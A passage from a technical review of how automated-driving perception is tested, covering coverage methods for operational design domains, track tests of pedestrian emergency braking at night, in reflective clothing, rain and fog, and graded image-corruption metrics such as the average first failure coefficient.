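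*Pairwise testing* is the usual way to shrink such a list. The tester makes sure that every combination of bands for any two variables occurs in at least one test, rather than covering every combination of all ten variables. Darkness and heavy rain then occur together at least once, as do darkness and fog, and fog and a wet road. According to Stefani and colleagues, one of EASA's objectives anticipates pairwise coverage of the ODD. They also describe CACTus, a framework that combines this style of testing with expert judgement to reduce an ODD to a manageable set of scenarios.

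Two variables with four bands each form 16 pairs. Each test contains only one of those pairs, so a suite that covers them all needs at least 16 tests. With ten variables, 16 tests are not enough. In a suite of exactly 16, every pair would have to occur exactly once, so each band would appear in exactly four tests. The first test would then share its illuminance band with three others, its rain band with three others and so on, for a total of 30 matches. There are only 15 other tests, so at least one would have to match the first in two variables. That would repeat a pair and leave another untested. In practice, covering every pair across ten such variables takes a few dozen tests, out of about a million possible combinations.

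Running fewer tests can miss failures that need three conditions at once. For example, a detector might miss a pedestrian only if the sun is low, the road is wet and the pedestrian wears dark clothes. Three variables with four bands each form 64 combinations. A suite of 30 tests covers at most 30 of them, so for any three such variables it leaves out more than half.

Detectors also fail less consistently than the ordinary software for which engineers developed pairwise testing. If two settings in a program clash, the program usually fails every time, but a detector that misses 20% of pedestrians in dark, rainy scenes will pass a single test in such a scene four times out of five. When a test does fail, the cause is hard to find because each test includes 45 pairs of conditions. Pairwise testing is a good way to begin, especially when tests are expensive, but passing every test is weak evidence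 that the combinations are safe.

### The DLR method

Stefani and colleagues take the opposite approach in their paper on completeness. They still require a test for every relevant combination, but try to shorten the list of combinations before counting them. Their method has five steps.

1. Grouping merges variables that describe nearly the same thing. Precipitation type and precipitation intensity could become one variable. The tester has to check that the merger doesn't hide a dangerous difference, for example by temporarily using finer ranges.
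2. Dependency analysis asks which variables constrain each other. Some dependencies follow from physics: if the sun is well below the horizon, illuminance can't be 100,000 lux. Others are only statistical, such as the tendency of fog to occur in light wind.
3. Constraints remove combinations that can't occur or don't matter for safety. Physical dependencies allow outright removal. A statistical one supports removal only if the certifying authority agrees to ignore very improbable combinations.
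4. Binning divides each remaining variable into bands, finer where a small change matters more for safety.
5. The coverage check sorts all existing tests into the resulting cells and computes

r = relevant cells with at least one test / all relevant cells

The requirement is r = 1. Until r reaches 1, the program lists the empty cells, and the tester writes new tests for them and repeats the check.

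The bands have to lie on a scale, so a category such as "time of day" must first be converted to a range of illuminance. Categories with no natural order, such as types of road user, do not fit this method and need separate treatment.

### The collision-avoidance case

The group tried the method on VerticalCAS, a simplified research version of a collision-avoidance system now in development for airliners. It advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. No camera or weather is involved, but the counting works as it would for lux and rain. Five variables describe an encounter:

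| Variable | Range | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the intruder relative to the aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 |
| Aircraft's own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | nine kinds | 9 |

Multiplying the bands gives 55,296,000 states. The group then reduced two variables to a single band each. They left out the previous advice because it is there to keep the advice steady, not to describe where the aircraft are. They fixed the intruder's vertical speed because the intruder flew level in all their scenarios. That left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 states.

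The next cut follows from how fast an aircraft can climb. A near mid-air collision means, vertically, that the two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other. If the intruder flies level, only the aircraft's own climb or descent can close the gap, at 3,200 feet per minute at most, or 53 feet per second. With τ seconds left, the largest height difference that can still end in a near collision is

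h = 100 + 53.3 × τ feet

up to the limit of 1,500 feet. Ten seconds before closest approach, h is 633 feet, so an intruder 1,000 feet above can't become a danger in time and the cell drops out. From about 26 seconds upwards the whole range of heights remains relevant.

A second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft and the intruder are already moving apart, for instance when the aircraft is below and descending. Together the two constraints leave 76,416 states.

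The group then sorted 1.97 million records from earlier simulations into these states. The records covered 2,001 of them, or 2.62%. Before the constraints, they had covered 6,455 of 192,000 states, or 3.36%, with an average of about 300 records per occupied state. The constraints discard more than two thirds of those occupied states. The group points out that nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. Still, the results suggest that a test programme can include millions of miles or images and cover only a small share of the possible conditions.

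Stefani and colleagues' claim that their reduction preserves all safety-relevant combinations holds only under their assumptions. By far the largest cut, from 55 million states to 192,000, came from fixing two variables, yet the declared range of the intruder's vertical speed still runs from a steep descent to a steep climb. If the intruder at 1,000 feet descends at full speed while the aircraft climbs, they approach at 107 feet per second, and ten seconds is enough for a near collision. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that the formula must then use the sum of both speeds. Restoring the 32 bands for the intruder would raise the number of states from 192,000 to 6,144,000, and the existing records would cover about 0.1% of them.

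The rule about aircraft moving apart is also harder to justify than the altitude limit. By the formula, the altitude limit removes only about a fifth of the 192,000 states, so most of the 60% reduction comes from the rule about aircraft moving apart. An aircraft descending away from traffic can start to climb if the system wrongly tells the pilot to, and with 40 seconds left it has plenty of time to reach the intruder. A tester of a neural network would want to find that kind of wrong advice, so it would be safer to keep those states on the list and perhaps test them less densely.

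Full coverage also takes many tests, even for this small problem. Pairwise testing of the same three variables would take at least 6,000 tests, because height and time alone form 100 × 60 pairs. The DLR method requires 76,416, and a road vehicle has many more than three variables.

### What a covered cell is worth

A cell counts as covered after a single test, whatever the result. If a car fails to detect the dummy at 5 lux in light rain, coverage rises as much as if it had braked in time. The group calls coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. Adding the cell to the operating envelope takes repeated tests, and a lower allowed error rate requires more of them.

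One test also doesn't represent every other scene in its cell. Two scenes at 5 lux in light rain can differ in the pedestrian's coat, the colour of the wall behind and the reflections on the road. The group adds that a neural network may represent scenes with similar conditions very differently, so even full coverage of the listed variables can leave much of what the network has learned untested.

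BSI and ISO both treat all attributes as equally important, and the DLR ratio gives every cell the same weight. A programme that follows the ratio will put as much effort into testing a cloudburst under a full moon as drizzle at dusk, though drivers encounter the drizzle far more often. An alternative, long available to software engineers, is to sample tests in proportion to expected use.

Weighting coverage by likelihood neglects rare dangers. Suppose one cell contains 0.1% of all encounters with pedestrians, and the detector misses half of the pedestrians there but only one in 10,000 everywhere else. That cell then accounts for five sixths of all misses, yet skipping it lowers the weighted coverage by only a tenth of a percentage point.

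Ideally, tests would be weighted by risk, meaning the likelihood of a combination of conditions multiplied by the chance of a failure there and the harm it would do. But the chance of a failure has to be estimated from the tests themselves. A reasonable compromise is to try every plausible combination at least once where the budget allows, then spend the remaining tests where failures have appeared or would do the most harm. Search algorithms that choose each test based on earlier results can automate part of this.

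### Conditions nobody thought to list

All of this assumes a good list of variables. ISO concedes that in practice no ODD description will cover everything that can occur where a vehicle is deployed, and therefore wants vehicles to have a fallback for when they leave their ODD. Four of the five DLR researchers behind the coverage method have also tried to reduce the dependence on experts' lists by deriving the ODD from recorded data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each record as a point in the space of variables and surround it with a bell-shaped function, which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. Points with close neighbours get wide bells and isolated points get narrow ones. The values at any new point *x* combine as

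α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₙ)

If two records contribute 0.6 and 0.5, α is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The point belongs to the ODD if α reaches a threshold. The group sets this threshold using held-back records, so that it wrongly rejects only a chosen share of valid conditions, such as 10%. Where people know that certain conditions are unacceptable, the program narrows the nearest bells until those conditions fall outside the ODD.

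The obvious alternative is a convex hull, the tightest outline without dents around all the records. If a fleet has driven on dry roads in darkness and on wet roads in daylight, the hull also includes wet roads at dusk, even though the fleet may never have driven in those conditions. In a test on the vertical collision-avoidance data, the group held out points from a region that it had declared outside the ODD. The hull wrongly accepted 55% of them and the new method 4%. When the group supplied other points from that region as counterexamples, the new method's rate fell to about 0.6%.

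The method is conservative. With a threshold meant to reject 10% of valid records, more than 99% of the points it accepted were inside the known ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the valid test points for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal system, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the ODD.

An unlisted combination of recorded variables therefore gets a sensible default. If rain at 3 lux never occurred in the data, it stays outside the boundary until someone collects records there. If it did occur, it falls inside, even though no expert thought of it and whether or not the system coped. Christensen and colleagues state that unsafe conditions in the records remain inside unless someone labels them, and that the result shows where data are dense rather than where operation is safe. The method draws something closer to the tested region than to an ODD, and it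 does not show the operating envelope.

The method cannot account for a variable that nobody recorded. If a drone boat logs light, wind and visibility but not sea spray on the lens, two moments with the same readings occupy the same point even if the lens is wet in one and dry in the other, and the program accepts both.

Testers are more likely to notice such a variable in the results. If a detector finds the dummy in 19 of 20 runs on Monday and in 8 of 20 on Tuesday, and both sets of runs belong to the same cell, the difference is unlikely to be chance. A variable that matters has changed and is missing from the list, and the tester can start by checking the lens.

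## Tests of whole cars in darkness, rain and fog

Motoring clubs and insurers test the whole car, because detecting a pedestrian at night is little use if the brakes come on half a second too late. They drive production models at dummies on closed tracks and record whether the car warns, when it brakes and whether it hits the dummy. They usually have no access to the software, so they can see that a car failed but have to guess which step went wrong. Four recent studies of this kind cover darkness, clothing, rain or fog.

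### How a pedestrian braking test works

The American Automobile Association (AAA) describes the procedure in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). The adult dummy is about 1.8 metres tall, has moving limbs and rides on a flat, self-propelled platform that stays within about 5 centimetres of its path. The car approaches at 40 km/h. The dummy starts 4 metres to the side of the car's centreline, reaches a walking speed of 5 km/h within the first metre and crosses at a right angle. The platform receives the car's position by radio and times its start so that the middle of the bumper would hit the dummy if the car did not slow down. Assuming steady acceleration, the dummy sets off about 3.6 seconds before the car would hit it, when the car is 40 metres away.

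The driver holds the accelerator steady until the car sounds a collision warning, then releases it within half a second and neither brakes nor steers. A sensor on the brake pedal confirms that the driver did not brake, and a microphone records the warning. The team began the night runs about an hour after sunset, using low beams and no street lighting. The asphalt was dry.

A run counted only if, in the last five seconds, the car stayed within 1.6 km/h of its target speed and the dummy stayed within 10 centimetres of its path. These limits matter because an extra 1.6 km/h adds about half a metre to the braking distance in a hard stop from 40 km/h, and some of the cars stopped with less than that to spare. Each car made at least five valid runs in every condition.

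The simplest pass criterion is that the car does not touch the dummy. Under this criterion, collisions at 11 km/h and 39 km/h count as the same failure, even though halving a car's speed cuts its impact energy to a quarter. Some testers therefore report how much speed the car lost before impact.

### From 0% to 60% at night

AAA had tested earlier versions of the same four models in 2019, and none of them warned, braked or avoided the dummy in any of 16 night runs. The newer versions avoided it in 12 of 20 runs, the 60% that AAA gives as its main finding. The table shows how many collisions each car avoided in five runs.

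| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility clothing | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All four | 90% | 95% | 60% | 65% |

No single car scored 60% at night with the dummy in ordinary clothing. The Camry avoided every collision. The Malibu stopped in time in only one of five runs. It braked in three others, and in one of those it hit the dummy at only 11 km/h.

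The Accord detected the dummy at a shorter distance in darkness. By day it sounded its warning 17 to 18 metres from the dummy and braked at about 11 metres. At night it gave no warning in two of the five runs and warned at 7 to 11 metres in the other three. In the worst of those three, it braked 5.9 metres from the dummy and hit it at 17.5 km/h. The Camry warned at about 22 metres both by day and by night, so low beams on an unlit road do not inevitably shorten the detection distance, at least not at 40 km/h.

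The Tesla did slightly worse by day than at night, more because of the test procedure than the light. With the dummy in ordinary clothing, the car gave a warning in all five daytime runs but never applied its emergency brakes. It slowed only because an electric car brakes gently when the driver releases the accelerator. At that deceleration, 0.2 g, a car needs more than 30 metres to stop from 40 km/h, but the warnings came at 24 to 27 metres. The car therefore could not have stopped in time. In the three runs without a collision, the dummy presumably moved out of its path, with 14 to 22 centimetres to spare. In the other two, the car hit the dummy at about 26 km/h.

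At night the Tesla did not brake until it was 2 to 4 metres from the dummy. That would be too late at 40 km/h, since stopping takes more than 6 metres even at 1 g. The car avoided four collisions because it had already slowed after the driver lifted off the accelerator. The software may well delay braking when a driver has reacted, but the test cannot show what it would have done if a distracted driver had kept a foot on the accelerator.

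Dressing the dummy in the high-visibility clothing that American road crews wear, a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, raised the overall night score from 60% to 65%. But the Accord, which had succeeded twice without the clothing, neither warned nor braked in any of its five runs with it, and hit the dummy at full speed each time. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance, although another Honda had shown the same weakness in an earlier study.

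### Street lighting and clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, ran that study. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three small SUVs from the 2023 model year, again at 40 km/h. They tested 24 conditions with low beams, combining three levels of street lighting (none, 10 lux and 20 lux), four dummy outfits and two crossing directions. Two more conditions used high beams and a dummy in black. The US highway authority recommends 20 lux for pedestrian crossings.

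The testers made up to three runs in each condition and stopped early if the result was clear, for example if the car slowed by no more than 3 km/h in two runs in a row, or by at least 37 km/h in both. Stopping early left more track time for conditions in which a car behaved inconsistently. Of the 167 runs, 59% ended in a collision.

Nearly all of those collisions involved two of the cars. The Subaru Forester hit the dummy once in 53 runs. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reduction for each combination, where 100% means that the car stopped in time:

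| Car and street lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on black | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

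With the dummy in white, the Honda lost 95% of its speed at 10 lux but only 62% at 20 lux. This is weak evidence that extra light can make a car worse, because each figure averages at most six runs, so one or two bad runs could account for the difference. No other car or outfit shows a drop of similar size, and Kidd and Spivey found no evidence that more street lighting made braking worse. The table does support the weaker claim that more light often fails to help. Lighting of 20 lux helped the Mazda a great deal when the dummy wore black but not when it wore white, and neither car slowed at all for the reflective strips at any light level.

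Switching from low to high beams also made a difference. On the unlit road, with the dummy in black, it raised the Honda's speed reduction from 0% to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%. A tester who records only "night, no street lights" therefore omits a condition that can change the result.

The strips were the most worrying case because they were meant to help. They marked the dummy's joints and limbs, a pattern that lets human drivers recognise a walking person quickly. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have treated the strips as separate pieces rather than parts of one body. They also note that real workwear puts the strips on fluorescent fabric, which might keep the body's outline visible. They leave that question for later research.

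Crash records fit these results. Earlier research that Kidd and Spivey cite found that pedestrian emergency braking reduces police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, but found no such benefit on unlit roads at night.

### Reflective workwear and schoolchildren

The German motoring club ADAC studied the effect of real workwear in October 2026. Its press release, reprinted by the Städtische Allgemeine Zeitung as *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten*, describes night tests of six cars: a Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. Testers first found the highest speed at which each car could avoid hitting a dummy without reflective clothing. They then repeated the test at that speed with the dummy in different clothing.

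This design compares each car with itself. The car, speed and darkness stay the same across the two sets of runs, so any change in the results should come from the clothing. The results cannot be used to rank the cars, because each had a different speed. The test is also severe, because a car has no margin left at the highest speed it can manage. At 40 km/h, a car that recognises the dummy a tenth of a second later travels another 1.1 metres and probably hits it.

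All six cars avoided an adult dummy in an ordinary high-visibility vest. When the dummy wore the standard reflective workwear of road crews, police and rescue services, nearly all of them failed to recognise it or did so far too late. All six recognised a child in dark clothing, but nearly all failed when the child wore reflective clothing and a school bag. The lack of margin probably doesn't explain these failures, because the cars avoided the dummy in the vest at the same speeds and ADAC describes the other reactions as absent or much too late.

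The Mercedes was the only car that still recognised the child dummy in reflective clothing, even when the dummy ran out from behind a parked car. But according to Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht*, with the adult dummy in workwear it warned too late or braked too little to prevent the collision.

ADAC thinks the software misclassifies what the sensors detect, and that makers could fix many of the cars with an update. Its spokesman told the news agency dpa-AFX that the club's experts suspect reflective strips close to the ground, such as those on work trousers, cause the problem (*Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*, wallstreet-online). That would explain why a vest is harmless, and it fits the results for strips on the limbs in the American study. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the Honda CR-V failed to respond to a dummy whose only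 reflective garment was a jacket, and at night the Camry and Tesla in AAA's test avoided every collision with a dummy in reflective trousers.

The type of sensor doesn't explain the failures either. Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí* notes that some of the six cars ADAC tested had cameras and radar while others had only cameras, and that the club did not establish the cause for any model. One way to find it would be to repeat the test with the same reflective strips at a different height on the dummy each time.

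Across the three studies, automatic braking failed for people in reflective clothing in two of three cars, one of four, and nearly all of six. The clothing and speeds differed, so the proportions are not comparable, but the weakness clearly extends beyond one maker. ADAC still advises people to wear reflective clothing, because human drivers do most of the braking and see reflective clothing much better than dark clothing.

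### Rain and fog in a hall

Testers can schedule a test for after dark, but not for fog of a given density. In April 2026 ADAC published tests from a weather hall in Roding, Bavaria, where the engineering company AVL can produce rain, fog and a low artificial sun. Interia's *Twoje auto hamuje samo?* describes the design and reports the scores. Six cars drove at 30 km/h towards a dummy crossing at 5 km/h and towards a soft target representing a stationary car with its tail lights on. 4activeSystems supplied the dummy and the soft target, and identifies both in *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*. The testers ran each scenario three times, or twice if the first two results agreed.

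| Car | Sensors | Score | Notable behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes CLA | camera, radar | 92% | braked even in dense fog, but once broke off braking for the dummy |
| Nio EL6 | camera, radar, lidar | 88% | little or no reaction when visibility was below 20 m |
| Tesla Model Y | cameras | 78% | warned in every scenario but did not always brake |
| Subaru Impreza | pair of cameras | 77% | announced poor visibility and switched itself off |
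| Volkswagen T-Roc | camera, radar | 65% | stopped working in dense fog |
| BYD Seal | camera, radar | 38% | almost no reaction in heavy rain or dense fog, and no warning |

With so few runs per scenario, the four-point difference between the Mercedes and the Nio means little, but the gap between 92% and 38% is large enough to matter. The scores are also averages over easy and hard conditions, so they can hide failures in particular conditions. Kurier's *Tesla, BYD oder Mercedes* reports that the Nio, which scored 88%, hardly reacted in the densest fog. The Mercedes's lapse came in light fog with rain, after it had coped with dense fog. According to Kurier, it detected the pedestrian, began to brake and then stopped braking for no apparent reason.

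Two cars with only cameras outscored two that also had radar. This is weak evidence against using several types of sensor, because the six cars also differ in their software and brakes. A proper test of radar's value would compare the same car with its radar on and off. The hall tests do show that fitting a sensor is not enough, because the BYD and the Mercedes list the same two types of sensor, yet one braked in dense fog while the other barely reacted.

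The test speed of 30 km/h limits what drivers can learn from the scores. On a wet road, with half a second's delay and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, a car needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 31 metres from 50 km/h. In fog with 20 metres of visibility, 14% of an object's contrast remains at 13 metres and about 1% at 31 metres. A camera system could therefore pass the test but, at an ordinary town speed of 50 km/h, have almost no contrast for detecting an object in time to stop. The test hall, which Interia reports is about 1,600 square metres, may be too small for faster driving.

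#### A car that switches off and a car that says nothing

When conditions were too poor for its emergency braking, the Subaru displayed a message that visibility was limited and shut the system down in a controlled way. ADAC called this exemplary. The BYD practically stopped reacting to obstacles in heavy rain and dense fog but gave its driver no sign of this.

Neither car protects a pedestrian in dense fog, so counting only collisions would have made the two look alike. But the Subaru's driver knows to slow down and watch the road, while the BYD's driver may rely on brakes that will not engage. In Aktuálně.cz's *Může se řidič v mlze spolehnout na senzory?*, ADAC's spokesman said that cars should warn drivers when poor visibility may limit their systems.

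A system that switched off in every shower would be nearly useless, even if it accurately signalled its limits, so testers should record how bad conditions have to be before a system shuts down. Interia reports that the Subaru's system was ready again after the driver restarted the car. If the system can't recover without a restart, a driver who leaves a fog bank could travel for an hour in clear air without automatic emergency braking.

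According to Interia, the Tesla warned the driver in every scenario, but in the harder ones it often did not brake on its own. A warning alone mainly helps drivers who are paying attention.

### What the rules require

In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which does not apply yet. It will require new cars and light trucks in the United States to have emergency braking that works for pedestrians. Cars must avoid touching a dummy in daylight and in the dark. In the dark tests, they must pass with low beams and with high beams, and the surroundings can provide no more than 0.2 lux, about as much light as a full moon gives. The Honda CR-V would fail, because with low beams on an unlit road it did not slow for a dummy in black.

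Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that the agency has moved the deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". American makers certify their own cars, and NHTSA feared that some would not be able to certify models they had already planned, and so could not sell them.

The track results support half of that argument. Much of the fleet looks unready, since two of AAA's four cars hit the dummy in most of their night runs, six years after the first test. But the technology exists, as the Camry avoided every collision and the Forester, a 2023 model, avoided 52 of 53 across all the outfits and light levels. Opponents of the delay can cite those two cars, both ordinary family models.

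NHTSA could answer that 40 km/h is an easy speed. The standard includes faster approaches, and a car needs about 26 metres to stop from 60 km/h on a dry road, twice as much as from 40 km/h. A manufacturer also has to be confident that every car it sells would pass, which is harder than passing five test runs. Even so, NHTSA could have staged the rule and kept the 2029 deadline for the lower speeds. AAA cites estimates that 7,318 pedestrians died on American roads in 2023, about 77% of them at night, so allowing two more years of new cars without a night requirement is a substantial concession.

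In Germany, pedestrian emergency braking has been compulsory on all newly registered cars since July 2026, wallstreet-online reports, but the law doesn't require the systems to recognise people in reflective clothing. European buyers get most of their information on how well the systems perform from Euro NCAP, which awards new cars up to five stars for safety. Euro NCAP tests pedestrian braking at night as well as by day and widened its range of scenarios in 2026, but according to Auto.cz it does not vary the dummy's clothing.

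Rain and fog count towards Euro NCAP's assessment from 2026. According to Interia, Euro NCAP relies on manufacturers' data for these conditions instead of running the tests itself, so ADAC wanted to check how far anyone could trust such data. A manufacturer can run far more tests in bad weather than a rating body can, so its data may be better than anything an outsider could collect, but outsiders can't tell whether it is. ADAC did not compare its results with the manufacturers' figures, so its hall tests don't show that anyone submitted misleading data, though they do show how serious the consequences could be if someone did.

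### What a fixed protocol leaves out

A fixed protocol makes results comparable. AAA repeated its 2019 procedure, with the same speed, crossing and headlamp setting, so it could compare the new result of 60% with the earlier 0%. If it had also changed the clothing or the lighting, it could not have told how much of the rise came from better cars.

The drawback is that car makers also know the protocol. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2024), written for tests from January 2026, even encourages them to liaise with the laboratory while it prepares the car. This is reasonable, since a badly calibrated sensor would spoil the result, but a maker who knows the dummy, its clothes and its walking speed can tune the software to them. Kidd and Spivey warn that test dummy specifications may encourage narrow designs that work less well on real people.

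The Honda CR-V may be an example. IIHS had rated its pedestrian braking at night "advanced" in a test where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. In the later study, the car did not respond to any dummy with a reflective jacket or strips. Clothing is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because with low beams and no street lighting the car did not respond to the dummy in plain black either. Whatever the cause, a buyer who relied on the rating would have expected better braking on an unlit road.

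AAA and Kidd and Spivey also put a dummy in the car's path on every run, so a car that braked hard at random would have done well in both studies. A maker who lowers the detection threshold to catch more pedestrians in the dark will usually get more false alarms too, so a night score is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms at the same setting. Land Line reports that truckers complained of emergency braking for the shadow of an overpass and for guardrails on a curve, and that NHTSA has been investigating 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks, some of which stopped completely in a traffic lane.

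No protocol can include every combination of clothing, lighting, speed and road surface. A rating body could keep a small fixed set of tests for comparing cars and add a few conditions drawn at random for each car, without telling the maker in advance. The extra results would not be comparable between cars, but makers could no longer score well just by tuning for the known dummy.

A fixed protocol also tests only a few levels of each condition. The Honda CR-V did not slow for a dummy in white on an unlit road, but slowed by 95% at 10 lux. It started to respond somewhere between those levels, perhaps at 1 lux or perhaps at 8, and the difference matters on a street whose lamps are old or far apart. To find that level, testers would have to vary the light in small steps and keep everything else the same.

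## Measuring the severity at which detection breaks down

Graded testing means keeping the scene fixed, making one condition worse in small steps, and recording the step at which the system stops detecting the object. On a track, a tester could dim the street lamps between runs. Most researchers instead use a computer to make ordinary photographs look darker or foggier, because thousands of altered images cost far less than a night on a track.

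The method grew out of image-corruption benchmarks. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich published a set of 15 artificial corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, frost and fog, for testing image classifiers. That year Michaelis and colleagues applied such corruptions to object detection for driving. Each corruption comes in five fixed severity levels. If a detector scores 40 on clean images and 25 in level 3 fog, the tester knows that this fog lowers the score by 15 points, but not how thick fog can get before the detector becomes unreliable. Level 3 also does not correspond to a visibility distance. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) used only the middle level because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong.

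### The average first failure coefficient

Pettersen and Zhu replace the few fixed levels with a fine scale. They start with an image *x* taken in normal conditions and a program φ that adds one adverse condition at strength *i*, from 0 (no change) to 1 (the most the program can add). For a detector M, the first failure coefficient is the lowest strength at which the output changes:

FFC(x) = min { i : M(φ(x, i)) differs from M(x) }

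The output "differs" if the detector names another kind of object, or if its new box no longer overlaps the original one by a set amount. The average first failure coefficient (AFFC) is the mean over all *n* test images:

AFFC = (1/n) Σ FFC(x)

The algorithm is a plain search from mild to severe:

1. Run the detector on the unaltered image and store the object and its box.
2. Add the condition at a strength of 0.025 and run the detector again.
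3. If the output still matches, raise the strength by another 0.025 and repeat.
4. At the first mismatch, record the strength and move on to the next image.
5. Average the recorded strengths.

Pettersen and Zhu used 100 images, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. They simulated seven conditions with Automold, a free program that adds weather to road images. They tested Faster R-CNN, two versions of the fast detector YOLO, and Detectron2, a library of detectors.

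| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.700 | 0.611 | 0.590 | 0.542 |
| Rain | 0.621 | 0.402 | 0.394 | 0.404 |
| Snow | 0.365 | 0.151 | 0.193 | 0.125 |
| Shadow | 0.512 | 0.195 | 0.202 | 0.104 |
| Sun flare | 0.844 | 0.527 | 0.504 | 0.545 |
| Brightening | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.165 |
| Darkening | 0.988 | 0.905 | 0.886 | 0.885 |
| Average | 71.9% | 43.5% | 43.0% | 39.6% |

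Faster R-CNN did best in every condition, but more than a third of its lead over YOLOv11s comes from brightening. Without that row, the lead shrinks from 28 points to 21. Unlike the other scores, its 1.000 for brightening is the top of the scale rather than a measured threshold, because Faster R-CNN never failed at any level of brightening.

By these figures, darkness is the mildest of the seven conditions for three of the four detectors and nearly so for Faster R-CNN. Confidence hardly changed until the darkening reached 90 to 95%, and Pettersen and Zhu conclude that the detectors can work in ordinary night conditions. The track tests of whole cars give reason to doubt this. Automold darkens an image by scaling down its pixel values, without adding noise. If a coat has a pixel value of 120 and the road behind it 100, darkening by 90% leaves 12 and 10, and the coat is still 20% brighter than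 the road. The coat disappears only when rounding makes the two values equal, as it does after darkening by 98%, when both become 2. That would explain why the detectors failed so late and so suddenly. In a real camera, photon noise would start to hide the coat much earlier. The simulated darkness is harsher than a real night in one respect, since Automold adds no headlamps.

A second experiment tested whether training on altered images raises the score. Oxford Brookes University's autonomous racing team supplied four versions of a YOLOv5s detector that finds the cones along a racetrack. The version with no adverse-weather training scored 83.9% across the seven conditions. Training on altered images and extra pictures of orange cones raised this to 89.6%, and raised the sun flare score from 65% to 92.5%. Two further rounds of training did not improve the overall score. In snow, the best retrained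 version scored 69.7%, below the original's 72.4%. Because the test used the same seven kinds of alteration as the training, the gains may reflect familiarity with simulated weather more than readiness for real weather.

### What the average hides

Pettersen and Zhu suggest using the AFFC as an operating limit. Faster R-CNN's value in fog is 0.70, so they expect it to fail above 70% fog. But the detector fails on many images at severities well below this average. For example, if it first fails on five images at severities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the average is 0.70, even though it fails on one of them at 0.2.

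The published standard deviations show how much this matters. Faster R-CNN's first failures in fog have a standard deviation of 0.184. If they roughly follow a bell curve, half the images have failed by 0.70, and 5% have failed by

0.70 − 1.645 × 0.184 = 0.40.

If no more than 5 detections in 100 may be lost, the limit would therefore be about 0.40. For YOLOv11s, whose results vary more, the limit would drop from 0.61 to about 0.16. The bell curve is only an approximation because the scale stops at 0 and 1. A tester who has all 100 values can find the limit without it by sorting them and taking the strength at which the sixth image fails. Pettersen and Zhu say that the average may need to be combined with the standard deviation.

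A bigger problem is that the AFFC compares a detector's output with its own output on the clear image, rather than with what is really there. A detector that mistakes a pedestrian for a post in the clear image, and keeps doing so up to a strength of 0.9, scores 0.9. The AFFC therefore measures how stable an answer is, whether or not it is right. The advantage is that nobody has to label the images by hand. A tester who has labels could keep only the images that the detector gets right when they are clear, and report how many images this excludes.

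Pettersen and Zhu also counted only the object that the detector recognised best in each image. In a street scene, that object is likely to be a large car nearby, so the detector could stop detecting a distant pedestrian at a strength of 0.1 without affecting the score. The AFFC does not include false alarms either, so a maker could usually raise the score by lowering the detector's confidence threshold.

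### A limit in metres

A limit of "40% fog" is hard to use, because nobody can measure it on a road. The perception characteristics distance (PCD), which Jiang and colleagues published in June 2025, is in metres, so it can be compared with a stopping distance. Here the weather stays fixed and the distance to the object increases:

PCD = max { x : P(y > y*) > p* }

In the formula, *y* is the score for one image (confidence multiplied by box fit), *y\** is the required score, and *p\** is the required probability that an image taken at distance *x* scores above *y\**. Unlike the AFFC, this score depends on the correct answer, in the form of boxes drawn by a person.

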